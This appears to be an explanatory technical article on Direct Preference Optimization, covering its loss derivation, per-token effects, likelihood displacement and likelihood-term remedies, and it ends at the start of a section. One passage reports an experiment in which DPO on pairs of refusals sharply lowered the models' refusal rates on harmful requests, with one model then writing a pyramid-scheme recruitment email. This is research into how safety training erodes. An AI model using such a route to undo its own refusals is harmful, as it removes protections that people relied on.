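# Direct Preference Optimization and its error-focused variants

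## What is Direct Preference Optimization, and how does its loss treat each token?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, is a prompt with two responses, one marked better (chosen) and one marked worse (rejected). Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, then the usual way to fit a model to people's preferences.

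Each response in a pair is marked better or worse as a whole. But a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a response marked worse may be wrong in only one or two tokens. This mismatch motivates the error-focused variants of DPO.

### The route that DPO shortened

Given a prompt and the response so far, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a full response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. After pretraining a model on large amounts of text, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on prompts paired with good answers and makes every token of those answers more probable.

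SFT trains only on good answers, while a comparison also includes a bad one. Comparisons are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, because judging two summaries takes less skill than writing a good one.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the older way to improve a language model using comparisons between responses. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They train it to score chosen responses above rejected ones. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. PPO needs another network, called a critic, to estimate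 the expected reward, and the language model has to keep generating new text throughout.

DPO has the same objective but uses only stored pairs. It involves two models. The policy is the model being trained, and the reference model, normally the SFT model, is a frozen copy used to measure how much the policy has changed.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation begins with the objective that reinforcement learning pursues. Write π for the policy, π_ref for the reference model, x for a prompt, y for a response and r(x, y) for the reward. The objective is to

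maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where E is an average over prompts and over the responses that the policy generates. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average, over the same generated responses, of the log-ratio log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]. The setting β (beta) fixes the price of moving away. Without that price the policy could drift into kinds of text on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse into repeating one high-scoring answer.

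This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimisation of the average of log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] − r(x, y)/β. Now define a new distribution that takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The partition function Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimise then becomes KL( π ‖ π_opt ) − log Z(x), averaged over prompts. Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so the best policy is the one that minimises the KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π_opt.

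For example, suppose only two responses are possible, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The best policy then gives the higher-reward response a probability of 73% when β = 1 and 99.995% when β = 0.1.

Nobody can use the solution directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues read the formula backwards instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy that is best for it:

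r(x, y) = β · log[ π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)

The last ingredient is a model of how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952, makes the probability of preferring one response depend only on the difference between two rewards. With y_w for the chosen ("winning") response and y_l for the rejected ("losing") one,

P( y_w preferred to y_l ) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

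where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β · log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. The one quantity that nobody could compute has dropped out.

What remains is a preference probability in terms of two language models. Putting the trainable policy in place of π_opt, and asking it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

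L = −log σ(m), with m = β · ( log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

The number m is the margin, and training increases it. Beta times a response's log-ratio serves as the reward, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

Two rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues use this to prove that writing rewards as log-ratios loses no generality, provided β is positive and the reference model gives every response some probability. The main assumptions are that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that there is enough data to fit it. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-ratios, so it sets no target for either response's own probability.

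In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO compared well with PPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. The pairs in those experiments were mostly separate attempts at the same task, such as two summaries or two replies, which would usually differ throughout, so the experiments did not test how DPO handles pairs that differ in a single number.

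### What the gradient does, and what beta controls

The gradient shows which way a training step moves the model. For one pair it is

∇L = −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ]

Gradient descent pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down with equal strength, scaled by σ(−m). This factor is the probability, according to the policy's implied rewards, that the pair's label is the wrong way round. It is 0.88 at a margin of −2 and 0.12 at +2, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly contribute little.

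That factor matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other without such a factor. On the Reddit task, it produced summaries that broke down into the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

Before training starts, the policy and the reference model are the same, so every log-ratio is 0 and the margin m is 0. The loss is therefore −log σ(0) = log 2, or about 0.693, and the factor σ(−m) is one half for every pair.

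The parameter β controls how strongly the policy is held near the reference model, and smaller values allow larger changes. For the loss to assign a 90% probability to the chosen response being preferred, the margin must reach log 9, about 2.2. The odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must then grow by a factor of 9^(1/β) compared with the reference model. With β = 0.5 the factor is 81. With β = 0.1 it is about 3.5 billion, though this change can be spread over dozens of tokens. β also multiplies the whole gradient, which on its own would make updates smaller when β is small. However, the common optimisers rescale gradients by their recent size, which largely cancels that effect. The main effect of a small β is therefore that the loss levels off later, after the policy has moved further from the reference model.

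Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for the Reddit summaries. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, tested seven values from 0.2 down to 0.002 on OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, using about 209,000 preference pairs. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, plain DPO did best near 0.02 and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002. They argue that a small β also amplifies the penalty on correct tokens inside rejected responses. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. The tests also used a learning rate five times that of the DPO baseline in their main comparison, so large steps may have contributed to the collapse.

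### The loss as a sum over tokens

In the code that Rafailov and colleagues published, four numbers per pair enter the loss: the log-probability of each response under each of the two models. Nothing in those four numbers indicates where a response went wrong. Each of them, however, is a sum. A response's probability is a product over its tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the log-ratio of a response splits into one log-ratio per token:

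a_t = log π( y_t | x, y_<t ) − log π_ref( y_t | x, y_<t )

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything in the response before it. The margin becomes

m = β · [ Σ a_t over the chosen response − Σ a_t over the rejected response ]

The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that this sum includes every token position and, unlike the loss in ordinary language-model training, is not averaged. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds that beta multiplies every token's term equally, regardless of how much the token contributes to the quality of the response. In *MuSC*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to this uniform treatment because a rejected response contains tokens that should not be penalized, and a chosen response can contain tokens that should not be rewarded.

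A small example makes the consequences visible. Take the prompt "There are 12 boxes with 3 pens in each. How many pens are there?" and this pair:

- chosen: "12 × 3 = 36 pens in the boxes"
- rejected: "12 × 3 = 34 pens in the boxes"

If we count each number, sign and word as one token, each response has nine tokens. Real tokenizers may split the text differently, but that doesn't affect the argument. The two responses differ only in the fifth token, so they are a near-identical pair.

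The first four tokens, "12 × 3 =", are the same in both responses, and so is the text before each of them. The policy therefore gives each of these tokens one and the same probability in both responses, and so does the reference model. Each token's log-ratio appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel exactly. Their gradients cancel too. This holds at every step of training, however much the policy has changed, because the two terms are the same function of the same parameters. Plain DPO neither rewards nor penalises a shared opening. (Random dropout or numerical rounding can leave a tiny residue in practice.)

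At the fifth position the tokens differ, but the preceding text is still the same. A logit is the raw score the model gives a vocabulary token before converting scores into probabilities. The difference log π("36") − log π("34") equals the logit of "36" minus the logit of "34", because the conversion subtracts the same normalizing term from both. At this position, the loss therefore pushes the logit of "36" up and the logit of "34" down, and does not push directly on any other logit.

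The last four tokens, "pens in the boxes", are also the same in both responses, but they follow different text. The model predicts "pens" after "12 × 3 = 36" in the chosen response and after "12 × 3 = 34" in the rejected one, so the two predictions can have different probabilities, log-ratios and gradients. DPO pushes the probability of "pens" up in the first context and down in the second, although the word is equally appropriate in both.

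| Part of the response | Chosen | Rejected | Text before it | Push from plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared opening | 12 × 3 = | 12 × 3 = | Identical | None: the terms cancel exactly |
| Differing token | 36 | 34 | Identical | "36" up, "34" down |
| Shared ending | pens in the boxes | pens in the boxes | Differs by one token | Up after "36", down after "34" |

The loss's effect on the ending depends on the probability the model already gives it. According to Dutulescu and colleagues, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has a total size of 2(1 − p), where p is the token's current probability. If the model gives "pens" a probability of 95%, the size is only 0.1. If it gives 50%, the size is 1. So although the loss treats tokens equally, highly predictable words have little influence on the model at first. In the rejected response, however, training lowers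 p, which makes this gradient larger, so a correct word that is barely affected at first may be affected more later.

The two contexts differ by a single token, so the upward and downward pushes on "pens" will usually act on much the same parameters and partly cancel. The remaining update can still do harm. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that for pairs of this shape, one DPO step is likely to lower the probability of both responses. This is a case of likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less probable while the loss falls.

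The position of the first difference therefore matters. If the example had read "There are 36 pens, since 12 × 3 = 36", and the rejected response had given 34 in both places, almost all the correct text would come after the first mistake and receive opposing pushes. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied JSON records, a structured text format full of brackets and field names, where the two responses share most of their tokens. It found that a visible part of plain DPO's update goes to these brackets and names, an effect it calls gradient dilution. Because of the cancellation described above, this effect can come only from the brackets and names after the first difference.

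### Giving tokens different weights

Once the margin is a sum over tokens, an obvious change is to let the tokens count differently. A token weight is a number that scales one token's contribution to the loss. With weights u_t for the chosen response and v_t for the rejected one, the general token-weighted loss is

L = −log σ(m), with m = β · [ Σ u_t · a_t over the chosen response − Σ v_t · a_t over the rejected response ]

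Huang and colleagues use a loss of this form, with weights on both sides. Setting every weight to 1 gives plain DPO. A mask is a set of weights that are each 0 or 1, and tokens with weight 0 drop out of the loss. In the pens example, a mask that keeps only the fifth token on each side removes the shared ending from the loss, which then pushes only the logit for "36" up and the logit for "34" down. Weights between 0 and 1 reduce a token's influence, and weights above 1 increase it.

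If the weights are constants during training, each token's own gradient is multiplied by its weight, and the common factor σ(−m) uses the weighted margin. *2D-DPO* (2024) scores segments of both responses so that well-scored segments of the chosen response get the strongest upward push, poor segments of the rejected response get the strongest downward push, and the rest of the text gets a weaker push. A weighted loss may not keep the justification of the original derivation. Dutulescu and colleagues regard theirs as a surrogate for the DPO objective, while *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) derives a weighted loss from a reinforcement-learning objective whose KL penalty is also weighted.

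The gradients for a token in the shared opening cancel exactly only when its weights in the two responses are equal. The chosen side contributes u_t times the token's gradient and the rejected side subtracts v_t times the same gradient, so the net contribution is proportional to u_t − v_t.

When the two weights on a shared token are equal, the net push is zero, so weights of 1 and 1, 0.3 and 0.3, or 0 and 0 all give the same training step. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) builds its preference pairs from a tree of reasoning steps, so the two responses often begin with a long stretch of identical reasoning. Its loss masks that stretch in both responses to stop it from contributing to the gradient. The stretch already contributes nothing in the standard DPO loss, so the mask does not change the training step. The mask would matter in a loss that adds another term on the chosen response, or in one that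 averages over tokens, because two responses of different lengths would then give the same opening token different weights.

Weighting the same tokens differently in the chosen and rejected responses can change what the model learns. Suppose a method keeps all weights in the chosen response at 1 but lowers those on "12 × 3 =" in the rejected response to 0.5, on the reasonable ground that this text is correct and doesn't deserve the full penalty. Plain DPO already applies no net penalty to these tokens. With the lower weights, half of the chosen response's upward push is unopposed, so training makes "12 × 3 =" more probable. The margin can therefore grow without any improvement in the arithmetic. If the policy raises the log-probability of each of the four opening tokens by 0.1, the weighted margin rises by β × 4 × 0.5 × 0.1, which is 0.02 at β = 0.1, while the relative probability of 36 and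 34 stays the same. Under plain DPO, the same change would add nothing to the margin.

The method of Dutulescu and colleagues lowers the weights only on the rejected side. Chosen tokens keep a weight of 1, while rejected tokens get weights between about 0.27 and 0.73. Every token in a shared opening therefore receives a net upward push of between about 0.27 and 0.73 times its full gradient, before the common factors β and σ(−m). This may well be harmless or even useful, since the opening belongs to the chosen response and the push resembles mild supervised fine-tuning on that text. But the push adds to the training signal as well as softening the penalty, so a gain from one-sided weights does not by itself show that the weights picked out the faulty tokens. Lowering the weights only on the chosen side would push correct shared text down.

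## Why can DPO make the better answer less likely when the two answers are nearly the same?

The DPO loss depends on the gap between two log-ratios, and that gap can widen while both responses become less probable. If β is 0.1 and training lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 1 and the rejected response's by 6, the margin is 0.1 × (−1 + 6) = 0.5, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474. But the chosen response now has only 37% of its original probability. The margin and the loss would be the same if the chosen response's log-probability had risen by 1 and the rejected response's had fallen by 4.

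Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* for cases where training reduces the loss but leaves the average log-probability of the chosen responses lower than at the start. The same definition applies to a single pair.

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so any probability the chosen and rejected responses lose must go to other responses. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In the pens example from the previous section, a shift from "36" to "thirty-six" would be benign and a shift to "35" would be catastrophic. Few answers to a mathematics problem are correct, so almost any displacement is catastrophic. Razin and colleagues offer this as an explanation for earlier reports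 that DPO tends to lower scores on mathematics and reasoning tests.

### Why the fall needs shared parameters

The fall would not happen if the model could adjust each token's logit separately. Take a pair that differs in one token, and let p_w and p_l be the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens at that position. A DPO step raises the chosen token's logit by some amount δ and lowers the rejected token's by the same amount. The chosen token's new probability is

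p_w / ( p_w + p_l · e^(−2δ) + p_rest · e^(−δ) )

where p_rest is the probability of all other tokens together. The denominator was 1 before the step and is smaller after it, so the chosen token always gains. If "36" starts at 60%, "34" at 30% and everything else at 10%, a step with δ = 1 takes "36" to 89%.

In a real model, the parameters that set one token's probability also affect many others. Write g_w for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and g_l for the rejected response's. After a small DPO step, the chosen response's log-probability changes in proportion to

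‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

The first term comes from raising the chosen response's probability, and the second is a side effect of lowering the rejected response's probability. The chosen response becomes less probable when the side effect is larger, which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be larger. The margin still grows, because its change is proportional to ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative.

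Near-identical pairs easily meet this condition. In the pens example both responses end with "pens in the boxes", and DPO pushes these words up after "36" and down after "34". Suppose the model gives each of the four words a probability of 95% after "36" and 70% after "34", and gives "36" itself 95% and "34" 3%. A rough calculation needs some simplifications:

- the model represents the two contexts identically;
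- each ending word has a single competitor;
- only the output layer changes;
- different positions do not affect each other.

With all changes in the same units, the log-probability of "36" then rises by 1 − 0.95 + 0.03 = 0.08. The log-probability of each of the four ending words in the chosen response changes by 2 × 0.05 × (0.05 − 0.30) = −0.025, for a total of −0.10. The chosen response's log-probability therefore falls by 0.02, even though the correct number has become more probable. The rejected response's log-probability falls much further, by about 2.5, so the DPO loss still decreases.

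A longer shared ending would make the fall larger, and the imbalance can grow as training lowers the ending's probability after "34".

### How one token can lose probability to its opposite

The better answer can also become less likely when each response is a single token with nothing after it, so a shared ending can't fully explain the drop. Razin and colleagues explain this case through the geometry of the model's last layer. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, h. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, called its unembedding, U_z, and the token's logit is the inner product U_z · h.

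For a single-token pair, DPO moves the hidden state h in the direction U_w − U_l, the difference between the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens. This changes the logit of every token z in proportion to U_z · (U_w − U_l), whether or not z appears in the pair.

An invented example with two-number embeddings shows how DPO can make the chosen answer less likely. Suppose the only tokens are "No", which is chosen, "Never", which is rejected, and "Yes". The hidden embedding h starts at (0.5, 3). The unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never" is (−1, 1), so training moves h towards (−0.5, 4).

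| Token | Unembedding | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | 4 | 3 | 82% | 12% |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 0) | 1.5 | −1.5 | 7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | 2 | 5 | 11% | 88% |

The first number roughly represents negation. "No" and "Never" both have some, but "Never" has more, so the direction from "Never" to "No" points away from negation and towards "Yes". The gap between the logits of "No" and "Never" has grown from 2.5 to 4.5, so the loss has fallen.

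The example keeps the unembeddings fixed. In the full analysis they change too, and the chosen token's log-probability moves at a rate proportional to

M − (1 − p_w + p_l) · (U_w · U_l) − Σ p_z · U_z · (U_w − U_l)

where the sum runs over all tokens other than the pair. M is never negative and collects the upward pushes, including the one from training the unembeddings. The chosen token is more likely to fall when its unembedding resembles the rejected token's, or when tokens that are already probable lie in the direction of the difference.

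Razin and colleagues measured this direction, U_w − U_l, for six combinations of model and token pair. In all six, the component perpendicular to the chosen token's unembedding, U_w, was larger than the component along it. For "No" over "Never" in Google's Gemma-2B, the components were 3.14 and 0.16, so training moved the hidden embedding in a direction nearly perpendicular to the unembedding of "No".

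### The single-token experiments

Razin and colleagues tested this account on three small open models from 2024. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say something like it, and the answer was a single token. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers to 1,000 such prompts. They then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with β = 0.1, repeated this with ten randomly chosen prompts, and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

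| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Gaining tokens with a similar meaning | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" | None notable |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another spelling of "no" | Spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" | None notable |
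| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" | None notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest fall was in Llama-3-8B, where probability moved from "Yes" to "yes" and to versions with a space in front. This was benign because these are separate tokens with the same meaning. Tokens with a different meaning gained probability mainly when the chosen and rejected tokens were close in meaning, as the geometric account predicts.

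These figures record the largest drop between any two points in training, and many of the drops began from a peak that training had produced. In four of the six settings, the chosen token was more probable after the 100 steps than before them, so those runs do not meet the paper's before-and-after definition of displacement. The harmful shift could also be brief. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after 5 steps. By step 25, the largest increase was for "no" with a space in front, which had risen by 0.90. The experiments show that DPO can make the opposite answer likely partway through training, and a developer who stopped at that point would have a model likely to give that answer.

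### A similarity score for whole responses

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position matter as well. Razin and colleagues summarise their effect in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and S_l the same sum for the rejected response. Then

CHES = S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖²

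The score measures how much the rejected response's summed embedding overlaps with the chosen one's, minus the chosen one's overlap with itself. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's likelihood. The formula has the same form as the earlier condition on gradients, but it uses hidden embeddings instead of gradients and reverses the sign. It also sets all the coefficients that depend on the model's predictions to 1. Razin and colleagues justify this by noting that over 69% of the coefficients were positive on average and that the score worked well in tests.

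Two identical responses score exactly 0, which is the highest possible score when S_w and S_l have the same magnitude. Among such pairs, the nearly identical ones therefore score highest. In the pens example, the model predicts each of the first five tokens from the same text in both responses, so only the last four hidden embeddings differ.

In the main test, Razin and colleagues computed CHES scores for pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and took 512 pairs at each of five points from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained a model on each group separately. The chosen responses became more likely in the lowest-scoring groups, but as the CHES score increased, their probability fell more. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the fall.

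Near-identical pairs may still cause displacement despite that negative result. Razin and colleagues report that Arka Pal and co-authors had already shown, in controlled settings, that pairs with a small edit distance can cause it. UltraFeedback's pairs are mostly separately written answers, so differences in edit distance among them are weak evidence about pairs that differ in one token.

Length also affects the score. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings in Llama-3-8B were positive, so a long rejected response raises the score by adding more terms. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one. The test did not compare CHES with length alone, so it is unclear how much of CHES's success comes from length. For their next experiment, Razin and colleagues used a version that divides by the number of tokens.

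### Training on refusals that produced fewer refusals

In that experiment, Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They took about 435 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse such requests, and set 15% aside for testing. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model they were about to train. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or as compliance, and refusals ranked higher. If both responses had the same label, a reward model picked the better one. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals.

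After one pass of DPO over these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and refusals on the test requests dropped by similar amounts. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell by about 48 in the Llama model and 59 in the Gemma model. One request was for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. The Llama model refused in both sampled responses before training, but wrote the email afterward.

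The answers in each of these pairs were similar in meaning, but their wording could differ throughout. The experiment therefore supports the general claim about similar responses more directly than any claim about pairs with one changed token. Training only on pairs of refusals caused the drop, and so did training only on pairs of compliant answers.

When Razin and colleagues instead paired a refusal with a compliant answer, using human-labelled responses from various other models, the chosen responses became more probable and refusals did not drop. But this comparison changed the source of the responses and the learning rate, which was a fifth as high, as well as the similarity of the pairs. For the original pairs, the researchers had picked the highest rate they tried at which the loss still ended below its starting value, so a lower rate might have done less damage.

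A fall in log-probability is also a poor measure of harm. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised CHES scores increased refusals, even though the chosen responses' log-probability still fell by about 46 in Gemma and 28 in Llama. The lost probability presumably went to other refusals.

### A proof in a model without context

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a related result in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, using a much simpler bag-of-words model that ignores word order and context. The model has one adjustable score for each token in the vocabulary and draws the token at every position of a response from the same distribution.

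In this model, a DPO step changes only the scores of tokens that occur more often in one response than in the other. For the pens pair, these are "36", whose score rises, and "34", whose score falls. Suppose all scores start at 0 and training has moved these two to τ and −τ. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the log-probability of the nine-token chosen response is

τ − 9 · log( e^τ + e^(−τ) + V − 2 )

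The logarithm is always larger than τ, so the expression is below τ − 9τ = −8τ. This upper bound falls steadily as training continues. Fisch and colleagues prove that such a bound never rises for any pair of responses of equal length, and that it falls at every step if the two responses differ in the counts of more than one token.

The chosen response's probability can rise before it falls. With V = 1,000, its log-probability starts at −62.2 and rises to about −58.4, when "36" has a ninth of the probability, equal to its share of the chosen response. After that, as "36" gains more probability, "pens", "boxes" and the other words lose it, and the log-probability falls to −80.4 at τ = 10. In the limit, the model writes "36" nine times in a row.

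Fisch and colleagues conclude that the chosen response's probability falls faster when the two responses are similar. DPO then pushes only on the few tokens that differ, and not on the tokens that make up most of the chosen response. Stopping training early only partly helps, because dissimilar pairs in the same dataset may need more training.

A real language model can make "36" likely after "12 × 3 =" without making it likely everywhere, so the proof exaggerates the danger. But it does show that sharing parameters across positions can lower the better answer's probability even when the embeddings have no special geometry.

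Fisch and colleagues also examine the case where each response has its own free parameter and no response appears in two pairs. The loss then approaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses' probabilities go to 0, provided the chosen responses keep some probability above 0, however small. Almost all the probability can end up on responses that never appeared in training. Changing β affects how fast training approaches these solutions, but not which solutions are optimal. The result does not show that gradient descent will reach the worst of them.

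### The influence of the rejected response

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the rejected response's disproportionate influence on the loss. DPO pushes the two log-probabilities with equal strength, but equal changes in log-probability are very different changes in probability. The derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability is βσ(−m) divided by that probability, so it can grow extremely large as the probability approaches 0.

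In their illustration, the chosen response starts with a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one with 0.1. Raising the chosen response's probability to 1 would increase its log-probability by only 0.92, which adds 0.09 to the margin at β = 0.1. Lowering the rejected response's probability from 0.1 to 0.0001 adds 0.69, and it can always fall further. Most of the possible improvement in the loss therefore comes from lowering the rejected response's probability.

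This argument is strongest for tokens the model already predicts with confidence, because their probability has little room to rise. A full response of a hundred tokens usually has a tiny probability, so it has plenty of room. And if logits were independent, the chosen token would still gain at every step. The imbalance between how far log-probabilities can rise and how far they can fall explains why DPO keeps pushing the rejected response down for so long. This push can also make the chosen response less likely because both responses depend on the same model parameters.

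Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, with DPO on UltraFeedback. The log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fell, the rejected one more sharply, and so did their combined probability. To make the dynamics visible, they trained on 1% of the dataset for 100 passes, far more repetition than ordinary preference training involves.

### Comparing the explanations

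Razin and colleagues review several other causes that earlier papers proposed for the fall in the better answer's probability. Fahim Tajwar and colleagues pointed to limited model capacity and to training on many examples at once. They and Pal's group also linked the fall to responses with several tokens. None of these is necessary, because in the single-token experiments the fall occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one prompt with one-token answers.

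Some of these factors can still make the problem worse. Razin and colleagues prove that a pair from another prompt can make a chosen token less likely, most obviously when that token is the rejected answer in the other pair. For near-identical pairs, the tokens after the first difference are probably a major cause, as the pens calculation suggests.

Rafailov and colleagues proposed another cause in 2024, the supervised fine-tuning that usually precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues repeated their single-token experiments on models without that stage. The probability of "Yes" in Llama-3-8B still fell, from 0.94 to 0.10, although the falls in OLMo-1B were much smaller than with fine-tuning. Prior fine-tuning may affect the size of the fall, but the fall can happen without it.

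Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland suggested a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of an unlikely response shifts that probability mainly to the response that was already most likely. They analysed a model with a fixed hidden embedding, but Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting, with one pair of single-token responses, the chosen token's probability can never fall, because training raises it more than the squeezing effect lowers it. The effect may still influence where probability goes in a full network, but it cannot by itself explain why the better answer becomes less likely.

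The embedding account fits the evidence best for single tokens and is less complete for long responses. It treats the hidden embedding of each stretch of text as a separate adjustable quantity, whereas a real network computes all of them with the same weights. This matters for near-identical pairs, because the two contexts are so alike that changing the embedding of one will usually change the embedding of the other. The theory also describes the direction of change at a given moment, not the outcome of a whole training run, and it generally can't predict which long responses will gain the lost probability.

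Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) later revived the capacity explanation in a different form in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. They point out that DPO's derivation assumes a model that can represent any set of response probabilities. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it may be unable to express the reward behind the preferences. DPO then finds the closest fit, which depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

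One example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single parameter θ that gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. All three probabilities start at one third. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, and the labels mostly favour the first, as they should. The model can fit these comparisons only by raising θ, which lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three. At θ = 0.5, its probability has dropped from 33% to 19%, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to about 1.88.

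The better answer can become less likely at the minimum of the loss itself, so neither unlimited, correctly sampled preference data nor a better optimiser would prevent this. The proof applies when β is large and the model stays close to the reference, so the fall does not depend on the large updates that a small β allows. The result from Gopalan and colleagues does not contradict the finding that an 8-billion-parameter model can show the fall on a single pair. In both cases, the model cannot raise the probability of one response relative to another without changing the probabilities of other responses that share its parameters.

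## Can near-identical pairs be used safely without singling out tokens?

Several remedies for likelihood displacement act on the whole response, so no one has to mark the wrong token. They change the loss, drop some pairs, or train on them differently.

### Likelihood terms

A likelihood term rewards the chosen response directly. Its simplest form adds constant pressure to the DPO loss:

L = L_DPO − α · log π(y_w|x)

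where α sets the strength. The added part is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning, and some versions divide it by the number of tokens.

DPOP, which Arka Pal and co-authors proposed in 2024, adds pressure only when the chosen response is less probable than it was under the reference model. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, give its loss, which changes the margin to

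m = β · [ A_w − A_l − λ · max(0, −A_w) ]

Here A_w and A_l are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, and λ sets the size of the penalty. While A_w is positive, the penalty is zero and DPOP is the same as plain DPO. Once A_w is negative, the chosen response's log-ratio counts 1 + λ times. (RISE, a method that the next section covers, also applies its likelihood term only under a condition.)

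The previous section gave two ways to reach a margin of 0.5 at β = 0.1. If the chosen log-ratio rises by 1 and the rejected one falls by 4, DPOP leaves the margin at 0.5. If the chosen log-ratio falls by 1 and the rejected one falls by 6, DPOP's penalty with λ = 5 cancels the whole margin. The loss then returns to its starting value, so lowering the probability of both responses in this way no longer reduces it.

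Under the simplifications of the earlier pens calculation, the chosen response in a near-identical pair stops losing probability once the upward push on it is about 1.84 times as strong as the downward push on the rejected response. DPOP achieves this with any λ above about 0.84, while a constant term needs an α of about 0.042 at the start of training with β = 0.1. DPOP's penalty is inside the margin, so it weakens with the rest of the loss as the margin grows. A constant term keeps its full strength, so a long run comes to resemble supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

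Neither form locates the error. A constant term raises the probability of all nine tokens in "12 × 3 = 36 pens in the boxes", including the shared opening that plain DPO leaves alone. DPOP's condition depends only on the total log-probability, so gains on the other eight tokens can offset a drop on "36".

### Dropping the most similar pairs

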